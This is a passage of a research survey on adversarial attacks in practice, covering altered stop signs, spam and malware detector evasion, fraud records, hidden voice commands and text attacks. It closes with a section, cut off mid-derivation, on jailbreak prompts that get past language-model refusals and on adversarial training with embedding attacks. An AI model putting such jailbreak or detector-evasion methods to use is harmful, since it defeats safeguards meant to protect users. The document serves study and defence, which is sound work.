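Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers they had built, one trained on American signs and the other on German signs plus American stop signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions and then filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. In the table, an attack counts as a success only if the classifier outputs the speed limit the attacker chose.

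| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in the form of words | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Subtle changes also worked here, as the poster covers the whole sign with a faint pattern. The abstract stickers often fooled the American classifier by only a small margin. From one position, the classifier gave "speed limit" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

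Conditions favoured the attacker, because Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both classifiers and cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With more random cropping, the share of pictures classified as the chosen speed limit fell to about 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one, though most of the others were still misclassified.

Gilmer and colleagues object that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works from every angle and in any light, and already happens. Covering the sign with a bag would also work. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, since signs blow down and some junctions never had one. The objection is convincing if the attacker only wants the sign to go unseen. It is weaker if the attacker wants the car to read a particular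 speed limit, or wants the attack to stay in place for weeks, because a passer-by is more likely to report a fallen sign than one with graffiti on it.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and presented their results at a security conference in February 2025. They used the roof of a car park to drive four recent car models from popular brands towards altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

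Wang and colleagues made the stickers using three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two public sign detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. One car recognized both types of sign and the other three recognized one each. With five pairs of car and sign, three methods and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and they tested each three times.

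Two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' own transfer tests. One of the two successes used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

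Wang and colleagues think that signs are hard to hide partly because cars store them in memory. In three of the four car models, a sign that the camera had detected for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car passed the place where the sign had stood. Stickers that hide a sign therefore have to work whenever the camera could detect it. If they work 90% of the time and the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, they hide it throughout only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. With the same ten chances, a fake sign that works only 10% of the time would register at least once in 65% of approaches.

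Real moments are not independent, but the effect can still be large. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. However, memory does not explain which cars resisted the stickers, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the only car the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably mattered as well.

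The tests covered one site, in bright sunshine, at 5 miles per hour, and three tries per combination are too few to detect an attack that works occasionally. They are still good evidence that a high success rate on a researcher's own classifier is a poor predictor of success against a car on the market. The result also supports Gilmer and colleagues' point about effort, because a bag over the sign hides it the whole time, so the car never detects a sign it could remember.

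### Whether any attack has to be invisible

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would fail unless its result was indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), after examining deployed systems with millions of users and full access to those systems. They found simpler attacks more likely and just as hard to stop. The paper gives no figures, and its first author had also worked on the stop sign stickers, but unlike most of the literature it draws on real products. *Rethinking adversarial examples* (Jabary, 2025), a thesis that surveys later research, also finds that imperceptibility is not enough to describe real threats. Its own attack overlays images with visible geometric shapes, like those in some CAPTCHAs,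 and causes about as many errors as existing methods with much less computation.

Small changes help an attacker get past reviewers who look for tampering, but reviewers who repeat the classifier's task give the attacker a reason to make larger ones. This applies to two attacks proposed in the literature. The first subtly alters a licence plate so that a speed camera misreads it. A driver who gets someone else's ticket can contest it, and anyone who checks the photograph will read the plate correctly because the change is too small to affect a human reader. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in any photograph would stop the reviewer from reading it too. The second attack alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank clerk who looks at the image will see the amount the customer wrote, and the bank can reverse the payment.

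Deniability is a better argument for subtlety, since an attacker who gets caught may want to claim that nothing happened or that it was an accident. Gilmer and colleagues accept that this is an advantage but not a requirement, because an attacker who cannot make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one. Visible changes, such as graffiti and tie-dye stickers, can also be deniable.

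Subtle attacks may also last longer. Once defenders notice an attack, they can collect examples of it and train a new classifier to resist them. Suppose a conspicuous attack works 99% of the time but is blocked after one use, while a subtle one works 40% of the time and lasts for ten uses. The first succeeds about once and the second about four times. An attacker who wants repeated access may therefore prefer a small change even if nobody would have stopped a large one the first time. However, the attack only has to go unnoticed, so it need not be close to any original or small in any norm.

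The claim that no attack needs to be indistinguishable has held up in the systems examined so far, but attackers may still benefit from being hard to notice.

Small changes are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to attackers. In a note to the paper, Goodfellow adds that research on them can be useful basic science if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and that it may later help with security. His co-authors largely agree, and suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning and stop describing it as protection against a threat. A forum post about the paper, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, gives a less flattering reason for the topic's popularity: the problem fits into one short equation and requires no knowledge of any particular application.

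### What real attackers do

If visible changes and simple tricks are usually enough, attackers should have little use for the methods in the research literature. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI. They found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved computing gradients.

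Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined a small number of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades.

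This sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss any page that an attacker had optimized well enough to look harmless with high confidence. The study shows that simple methods work against a modern detector, but it cannot rule out that some attackers use advanced ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their presentation that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

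A 2021 contest gives some idea of what skilled attackers choose when they can use any method. Participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries may have taken more time. Research rarely accounts for this kind of effort. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

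Lists of real attacks also need care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had described as real, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organization. In some, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

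Later work has not overturned these findings but has added little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers programs that detect network intruders, repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese for this and reports no new search. It also argues that outsiders normally cannot see such a program's internals or query it, so blind changes are more practical.

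An attacker can still do harm without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might try random variations of a file and keep the best one each time. This is the same search with guesses in place of gradients. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers with full knowledge of a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so they recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. That limit would have to be very low to stop an attack like the random lines on MNIST, which took a median of six tries.

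## Programs, e-mail and database records

A bank's fraud detector receives each transaction as a row of values, such as the amount ($200) and the device used (an Android phone). Such a row has no appearance, so it is unclear what would make a change to it imperceptible. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) ask whether changing $200 to $201, or Android to iPhone, would count. They conclude that the question has no good answer and may not matter. A fraudster gains more by getting $2,000 past the detector than $200, even though the change is obvious.

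The recipient of a spam message has no earlier draft to compare it with, and hardly anyone reads an app's code before installing it, so the attacker's changes need not be imperceptible. They are limited in other ways, because malware must still do its damage and spam must still make its offer. The altered object must be valid, since a program that won't start is useless. Each change also requires money or effort, or reduces sales. In the classification by Gilmer and colleagues, most of these attacks are content-constrained.

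### The price of disguising spam

Researchers described attackers by their costs years before norms became standard. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message x has a cost, and W(x, x′) is the total cost of turning x into x′. Getting a spam message delivered instead of blocked is worth ΔU to the spammer. The spammer finds x*, the cheapest version that the filter lets through, and sends it only if

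$$W(x,\,x^{*})<\Delta U$$

An attacker can make a change of any size as long as they gain from it, but a spammer has no reason to alter an e-mail so much that it no longer sells the product.

Suppose a linear spam filter adds up points for the words in a message and blocks any message that scores above 0. A spam message scores 4.0, and each harmless word the spammer adds subtracts 0.5. After five added words the score is still 1.5, so a guarantee against five added words holds. Eight added words bring the score to 0, and the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

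If each added word costs one unit and a delivered message earns 20, a spammer who adds nine words makes a profit of 11. The filter is safe from this spammer only if the disguise costs more than it earns. For example, a message that starts with a score above 10 stays blocked even after 20 added words, which would cost as much as delivery earns.

Training on large changes causes fewer labelling problems here than with photographs. A sales pitch with 50 harmless words added is still a sales pitch, so the developer can label it "spam" without asking anyone. But filters also use harmless words to recognize legitimate mail. A filter that doesn't let these words lower the spam score, such as a monotone classifier, may block more legitimate mail.

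Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, which scores words much as in the example above. A delivered spam message was worth 20 units to the spammer, who could add words at one unit each, add words at a tenth of a unit per character, or replace words with synonyms at one unit each.

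| Spammer's disguise | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 481 | not reported |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter takes the disguise into account. An ordinary filter estimates the probability that a spammer would write the message x′ it has received. The adversary-aware one adds up the probabilities of all the messages x that the spammer would have turned into x′:

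$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here A(x) is the version the spammer would send if the original message were x. A spammer who incurs a penalty for each added word adds no more than necessary, so disguised messages end up just inside the filter's limit. A message just inside the limit is suspicious if it is full of the harmless words that carry the lowest penalty. When the spammer added words, this filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

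The result depends on the generous assumptions that the filter's designer knows how much effort each change takes the spammer and what the spammer gains by evading the filter, and that the spammer plays the best strategy against the ordinary filter without anticipating the adversary-aware one. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides respond to each other over many rounds in which the spammer could only add words, and they never reached a stable state. Once spammers used a harmless word often, the retrained filter no longer treated it as harmless. Spammers then dropped the word, which made it look harmless again, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. The adversary-aware filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

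### Searching for a disguise without seeing the filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, removed the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. The cost of a message x is

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^{a}|$$

where xᵃ is the message that would sell the product best and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. Removing the product's name, for instance, would cost more than removing most other words.

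This is a weighted ℓ1 distance, so a cost function can look much like a norm. But the spammer chooses the starting point, xᵃ, and tries to keep the distance small only because changes hurt sales. If the lowest-cost message that gets through is far from xᵃ, the spammer can still send it.

The search starts from a legitimate message that the filter accepts and moves it towards the ideal sales message. Each step removes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with one, and keeps the result if the filter still accepts it. Lowd and Meek prove a bound for linear filters whose features are either present or absent, when all changes count equally. The final message differs from the ideal one in at most twice as many features as the closest message the filter accepts. They also prove that it can be computationally intractable to determine whether a given feature ever affects such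 a filter's output. The spammer can therefore find a nearly optimal message without working out how the whole filter behaves.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The spammer could add or remove words from a fixed list. Lowd and Meek ran each setting 1,000 times.

| Filter | Word list | Median number of changes | Largest number of changes | Median number of test messages |
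|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 723 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 761 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 49 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 72 | 10,000 |

In more than half of the runs, the disguise was at most 17% larger than the smallest possible, and it was never more than 50% larger. These figures leave out 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, in which the search never found a word that changed the filter's output. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually avoid this failure by starting from different messages.

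A test limited to five changed words could miss a difference between the two filters. At least half of the successful searches against the maximum entropy filter found a disguise that needed no more than 20 changes, while at least half of those against naive Bayes did not. The number of test messages is a weakness of the attack, because the limit on suspicious inputs that Evtimov and colleagues recommend would end the search almost at once. Lowd and Meek say that knowledge of spam can greatly reduce the number needed, but the spammer would still have to learn something from each reply.

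### Feature space and problem space

A spammer who adds a word to a message changes only one feature, but it is harder to change one feature of a program without changing others. A malware detector usually receives a list of features computed from the file, such as which permissions an app requests and which web addresses it contains. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. A function φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z).

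An attacker with a photograph can work on its pixels directly, because changing the pixels changes the photograph. With a program, the attacker may calculate which features would fool the detector and still not know how to write a program that has them. There may be no such program, or none that still does what the attacker wants. Pierazzi and colleagues describe the limits on a real attack under four headings:

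- Available transformations are the changes the attacker is able to make. Adding code to a program, for example, is less likely to break it than removing code.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the attacker has to rely on tests or on changes that are safe by design.
- Plausibility means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a real one.
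- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives routine processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

None of the four requirements limits distance from the original. In attacks on images, researchers often use a norm as a substitute for the second and third, but a program can satisfy all four after very large changes.

A real change also tends to alter features that the attacker had no wish to touch. Code that calls a function has to supply the values the function needs and include the libraries it depends on, and each of these may count as a feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η stands for the side effects, the altered program z′ has the features

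$$\varphi(z')=x+\delta+\eta$$

Suppose a linear detector blocks any program with a score above 0, and a piece of malware scores +2.0. The attacker wants to add a feature worth −2.5, which would bring the score to −0.5. But the code that provides this feature also adds two others, worth +0.4 and +0.3, so the score is +0.2 and the detector still blocks the program. Side effects can also help the attacker.

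Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the constraints that real objects impose. Ruling out every such feature-space attack would therefore rule out real attacks too. A feature-space attack does not guarantee a real one, because side effects of changing the real object may make the attack fail. It does guarantee one if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, as with the pixels of a digital image.

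A norm ball in feature space covers the wrong set of changes, so it does not give the developer this assurance. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that an attacker can make a large change without affecting the malware by inserting many instructions that do nothing. Removing a single script tag is a small change, but it may disable the malware. Other small changes are impossible, such as making a PDF file smaller solely by adding an object to it.

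### An experiment on Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested a real attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, about a tenth of them malware. The attack targeted two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN is a linear detector that records which components an app contains. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly over the features, so an attacker has to change more of them.

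The attack copied parts of harmless apps into the malware and removed nothing. It chose the parts by their total effect on the score, including estimated side effects. To keep the result plausible, it rejected any part that needed more than one new permission or a permission that Android lists as dangerous. The researchers designed the additions so the app would behave as before, then installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone.

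Every app that the software managed to build got past the detector. Faults in the software stopped some of the attempts:

| Detector | Attacker's aim | Share of attempts that produced an app | Share of those apps that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just pass | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Pass by a wide margin | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just pass | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Pass by a wide margin | 73.3% | 100% |

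Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than 2,000. Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, as its designers intended, but the finished apps differed little in size and complexity from those that fooled DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Adding the extra features hindered the attacker little, so counting changed features overestimates the protection Sec-SVM gives.

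The hardened detector, Sec-SVM, was also worse at finding unaltered malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM only 4,108. Sec-SVM therefore missed almost a third of them without any attack, although Pierazzi and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the two detectors to problems in training Sec-SVM.

The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detector it was attacking, and both detectors examined an app's code without running it. A detector that monitors a running app would be harder to fool with additions that don't change the app's behaviour. No human analyst judged the altered apps, so the evidence that they are plausible is indirect. Even so, very few attacks failed at the step from feature space to working programs.

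### Whether training in feature space protects real files

Running a real attack on thousands of files during training is slow, so developers would prefer to train on altered feature lists. Tong and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using four detectors for malicious PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, analyze a file's structure. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, such as the author's name. One version uses the values of these features, and the other uses only whether each value is zero.

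The feature-space attack in training looked for a feature list x that minimized

$$f(x)+\lambda\,\|x_M-x\|_2^2$$

where f is the detector's score for malice, x_M is the original malicious file's feature list and λ sets the price of a change. The final test used EvadeML, an attack that alters real PDF files at random, keeps the most promising versions and repeats. It runs each version in an isolated computer, called a sandbox, to check that the file is still malicious. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a version that passed.

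| Detector | No special training | Trained on feature-space attacks | Same, with essential features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, actual values | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Training in feature space therefore helped wherever it was needed, but it left the structural detectors far weaker than training on the real attack did. The choice of features also mattered, since reducing PDFRate's feature values to zero or nonzero raised its robustness from 2% to 100% without adversarial training.

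The fourth column shows a simple fix. Tong and colleagues identified "conserved features", which are features an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 are conserved. Tong and colleagues then repeated the feature-space training but did not let the attack change these features.

Training against a weaker attack probably produced a stronger detector because it avoided mislabelled examples, a problem that also affects photographs of frogs and deer. An attack that can change any feature may remove the part that makes a file malicious. Training then labels the features of a harmless file as malware. Holding the conserved features constant keeps the payload in place, so the label stays correct. The results on ordinary files fit this explanation, since SL2013 distinguished harmless files from malicious ones better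 with this constraint than without it.

A detector cannot rely on the conserved features alone. A version of SL2013 that used only these features resisted EvadeML on every file, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware when Tong and colleagues set it to flag 4% of harmless files. These features are also hard to identify from the data. A standard statistical method that selected eight features for SL2013 found only three of the conserved ones, because many features common in malware, such as a missing author's name, are easy for an attacker to change.

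Training on a real attack may protect only against that attack. Tong and colleagues tested the detectors that resisted EvadeML against other attacks. Most of them failed every time against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, but the detectors trained in feature space with the conserved features fixed resisted it every time. (The MalGAN test did not produce actual PDF files, but it only added features, which an attacker could do by adding objects to a file.) Another attack exploited a fault in the way PDFRate reads files to hide some of the conserved features. It reduced the robustness of the version trained on EvadeML to 30%, while a version trained in feature space with the conserved features fixed kept 98%.

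The structural detectors remained partly vulnerable to a different attack, which inserts malicious code into a harmless file. Tong and colleagues suspect that such detectors may be inherently hard to protect. With that exception, the best training method in their study used a feature-space attack with no fixed size limit and a few rules about what malware needs.

### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues propose reviving cost-based models of attacks for tabular data, such as database records. They note that researchers largely abandoned these models after the discovery of adversarial images. Their simplest attacker has a fixed budget in dollars. The cost c(x, x′) of changing a record is the sum of the costs of changing each value, so it can cover categories such as the type of phone, and an increase can cost more than a decrease.

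A fixed budget still treats every record alike, although some are worth far more to a fraudster than others. Kireev and colleagues therefore add the gain g(x) from a successful attack and the smallest profit τ that the attacker will accept. If the disguise does not affect the gain, the attacker goes ahead only when

$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau$$

The right-hand side is a separate budget for each record, which depends on how much the attacker can earn from it. Suppose a fraudster wants a profit of at least $100 and it costs $150 to disguise a transaction. The fraudster will disguise a $2,000 transaction, which has a budget of $1,900, but not a $200 transaction, which has a budget of $100.

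A single budget for both transactions would be wrong for at least one of them. Training with a $100 budget would leave out disguises that are highly profitable for the larger transaction, while a $1,900 budget would prepare the detector for someone who spends more than nine times the value of the smaller one. Kireev and colleagues found that training with equal budgets can make a detector less robust against attackers who care about value. Training with budgets based on gain worked well against both these attackers and those with a fixed budget.

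The tests covered three kinds of record. The first was more than 3,400 Twitter accounts. A bot's operator can buy older accounts, likes and retweets on illegal markets. The second was about 600,000 card transactions, in which the attacker could change the card type, e-mail domain and device type. The third was data on 300,000 home loan applicants, in which the attacker could change 28 of the 33 values.

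The attack changes one value at a time, always choosing the change that most raises the detector's probability of "legitimate" per dollar. For example, a new e-mail domain might cost $1 and raise the probability by 5 percentage points, while a different phone might cost $20 and raise it by 40. The attack would change the domain first, since it gains 5 points per dollar instead of 2. On the card transactions, keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one produced the same success rate to the nearest percentage point.

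Finding one disguise this way can take thousands of queries to the detector, which is too slow for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the training attack use impossible records, such as a payment made 60% from an Android phone and 40% from an iPhone. They count a 40% switch as costing 40% of the cheapest full switch. The permitted records then form a weighted ℓ1 ball, which PGD can search quickly. Training still limits the size of the attack, but the limit is in dollars and varies with the record. The ball contains every real disguise within the budget, as well as many impossible ones.

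Two simplifications make the method easier to use than it would be in practice. The attack treats the values it can change as independent, but changing one entry in a real record may force a change in another, much like a side effect in a program. It also ignores whether the correct label stays the same. Kireev and colleagues argue that any change is a threat if the attacker can afford it and it achieves their goal. This is convincing for a stolen card, since using a different phone does not make the payment honest, but less so for a loan applicant, who might change a record by becoming more likely to repay and so should be approved.

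The defender also has to estimate the attacker's prices. The estimates don't have to be exact, as long as they aren't too high, because a detector that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one who pays more. Overestimating them is dangerous because if, for example, aged Twitter accounts become cheaper than the developer assumed, an attacker with the same budget can make changes that training didn't cover.

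## Speech, text and language models

An attacker can make a stranger's phone carry out a voice command by saying it aloud. The attack works even though the phone transcribes the command correctly, and it fails only if the owner overhears the command and cancels it. For attacks on voice assistants, the size of a change to the audio therefore matters less than who is listening and what they would object to.

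### Commands that only a machine understands

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, looked for sounds that a device accepts as a command but a person cannot understand. If f is the speech recognizer, y is the command and A is the set of sounds that a person would not recognize as speech, the attacker needs

$$x\in A \quad\text{with}\quad f(x)=y$$

This definition does not refer to an original recording or a perturbation budget ε. The sound can be loud and strange, as long as people cannot make out the words.

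A speech recognizer first reduces each fraction of a second of sound to a short list of numbers. Carlini and colleagues altered voice commands to keep the information that goes into this list and degrade the rest, which human listeners use. Their first attack required no knowledge of the recognizer's internals. They played the commands to two smartphones about three metres away, with background noise. Paid listeners transcribed recordings of the same commands, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcription kept the command's meaning.

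| Command | Phones, unaltered | Phones, altered | Listeners, unaltered | Listeners, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Carlini and colleagues had thought their altered "Call 911" was unintelligible, but listeners understood it better than the original. The researchers conclude that an attacker who knows the words is a poor judge of whether others can understand them, and should test several versions on strangers.

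A second attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recognizer. Sphinx transcribed the hidden command correctly in 82 of 100 attempts, but 1 of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning. In another test, the researchers placed a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. The conditions favoured the attack, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room. One command took 32 hours to compute.

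### Recordings that sound ordinary

Two of the same researchers, Carlini and Wagner (2018), later took the opposite approach in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They added noise to an existing recording so that DeepSpeech, a neural network for transcription, produced a phrase of their choice. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), they capped the loudness of the noise at every moment. This cap is much like an ℓ∞ budget.

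Discover's *You hear one thing, but the computer hears another* reports that the attack worked on all 100 speech clips the researchers tried. They also hid text in classical music. The hidden text could be much longer than the speech in a recording, at up to 50 characters per second.

*Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that adding random noise too faint to hear stops most of these near-copies from working. It also describes the attack's own noise as non-negligible, whereas the 2019 review calls it inaudible. The hidden commands for Sphinx did work when played over the air, but the comparison is unfair because the recognizers differed and Carlini and colleagues had played and re-recorded the sound while designing it.

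A near-copy of the original audio is useful when a listener expects particular content. Someone watching a music video would notice a burst of garbled noise, even without understanding it, but might accept a slightly hissy song. If the listener would ignore an odd noise, a hidden command is enough, and if nobody is in earshot, the attacker can use plain speech.

Carlini and colleagues considered having the device beep whenever it accepts a command. The beep helps only if the owner is present and can still undo the action. It should work equally well against attacks that are near-copies of harmless audio, since the device beeps regardless of how the attack sounded.

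### Why a small edit can matter more than a large one

Every colour value in a photograph can change by 1/255 without any visible effect, but text has no steps that small. A reader could see even the smallest edit, unless it only swaps in a lookalike character, such as a Cyrillic letter for an identical Latin one. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Readers can still overlook an edit. In one of the paper's examples, changing "film" to "films" made a classifier label a negative review positive.

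The number of edited words is a poor guide to whether the correct label has changed:

| Review | Words changed or added | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The film was never boring. | 0 | Positive |
| The film was always boring. | 1 | Negative |
| The film was never boring. I saw it on Tuesday at the cinema near work. | 10 | Positive |

For this review, ε*(x) is one word. A budget of one to nine words includes the reversal but not the harmless addition. A budget of ten includes both, so adversarial training would teach the classifier to label "always boring" as praise. The reversal is also smaller when counted in characters, at 6 edits compared with 45 for the addition.

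Checking every altered text by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic substitutes. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a shift from limits on the number of edits to limits on the change in meaning. An attack may have to choose replacements from a list of synonyms, or from words whose vectors lie close to the original word's vector. A vector here is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word, arranged so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart. Other programs assign a vector to a whole sentence. The usual score for two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

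$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A text attack can constrain its edits by the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the original and edited sentences. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and the attack accepts an edit if the score is above a threshold. Neural networks usually compute the sentence vectors, so the score can be wrong in the same way as LPIPS, the learned distance between images. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) studies adversarial examples that arise from errors in such constraints.

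### Whether published text attacks preserve meaning

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms. Their creators intended the altered texts to keep their meaning, stay grammatical and look unmodified. Human judges rated how strongly they agreed that each text had kept its meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). Both attacks failed, with averages of 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack.

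In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, but most readers would probably also consider the new text negative.

Using grammar-checking software, Morris and colleagues found that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. Human judges could also tell TextFooler's sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

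They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human ratings to set the similarity thresholds, at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. The classifier was BERT, a widely used language model.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter version | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
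| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences on films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Removing it raised the stricter attack's success rate to between 53% and 87% across five datasets, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points. Weak limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but with the same limits for both, GeneticAttack's search method did slightly better.

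Much of these classifiers' apparent weakness therefore came from edits that may have changed the correct label. However, the low success rates apply only to attackers who swap synonyms. An attacker who can rewrite whole sentences has many more options, and Morris and colleagues do not establish how well BERT would resist careful paraphrases. They also note that readers of a pirated PDF, like viewers of the pirated boxing match, accept visible changes as long as the meaning stays the same.

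Low-quality edits also make poor training data. Adding 7,382 TextFooler examples to the training set lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding 825 examples from the stricter attack raised it slightly. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust.

### Adversarial training for language models

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt that gets around the refusal is called a jailbreak. The attacker only needs the harmful answer, and usually no person reads the prompt before the model responds, so the prompt can be long, odd or partly meaningless. Some attacks reword the whole request, and others add text to it.

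Developers can train a model on adversarial prompts, but finding them is slow because text changes in discrete steps. For R2D2, an earlier training method, each attack took 2,570 passes through the model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, reduced this to 20 by changing the prompt's embeddings instead of its words. Embeddings are the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens, which are words or parts of words. They can change by any amount, so a gradient search such as PGD works on them as it does on pixels.

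Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ the harmful answer. The attack moves the embedding of every token by up to ε in whatever direction makes the harmful answer most likely:

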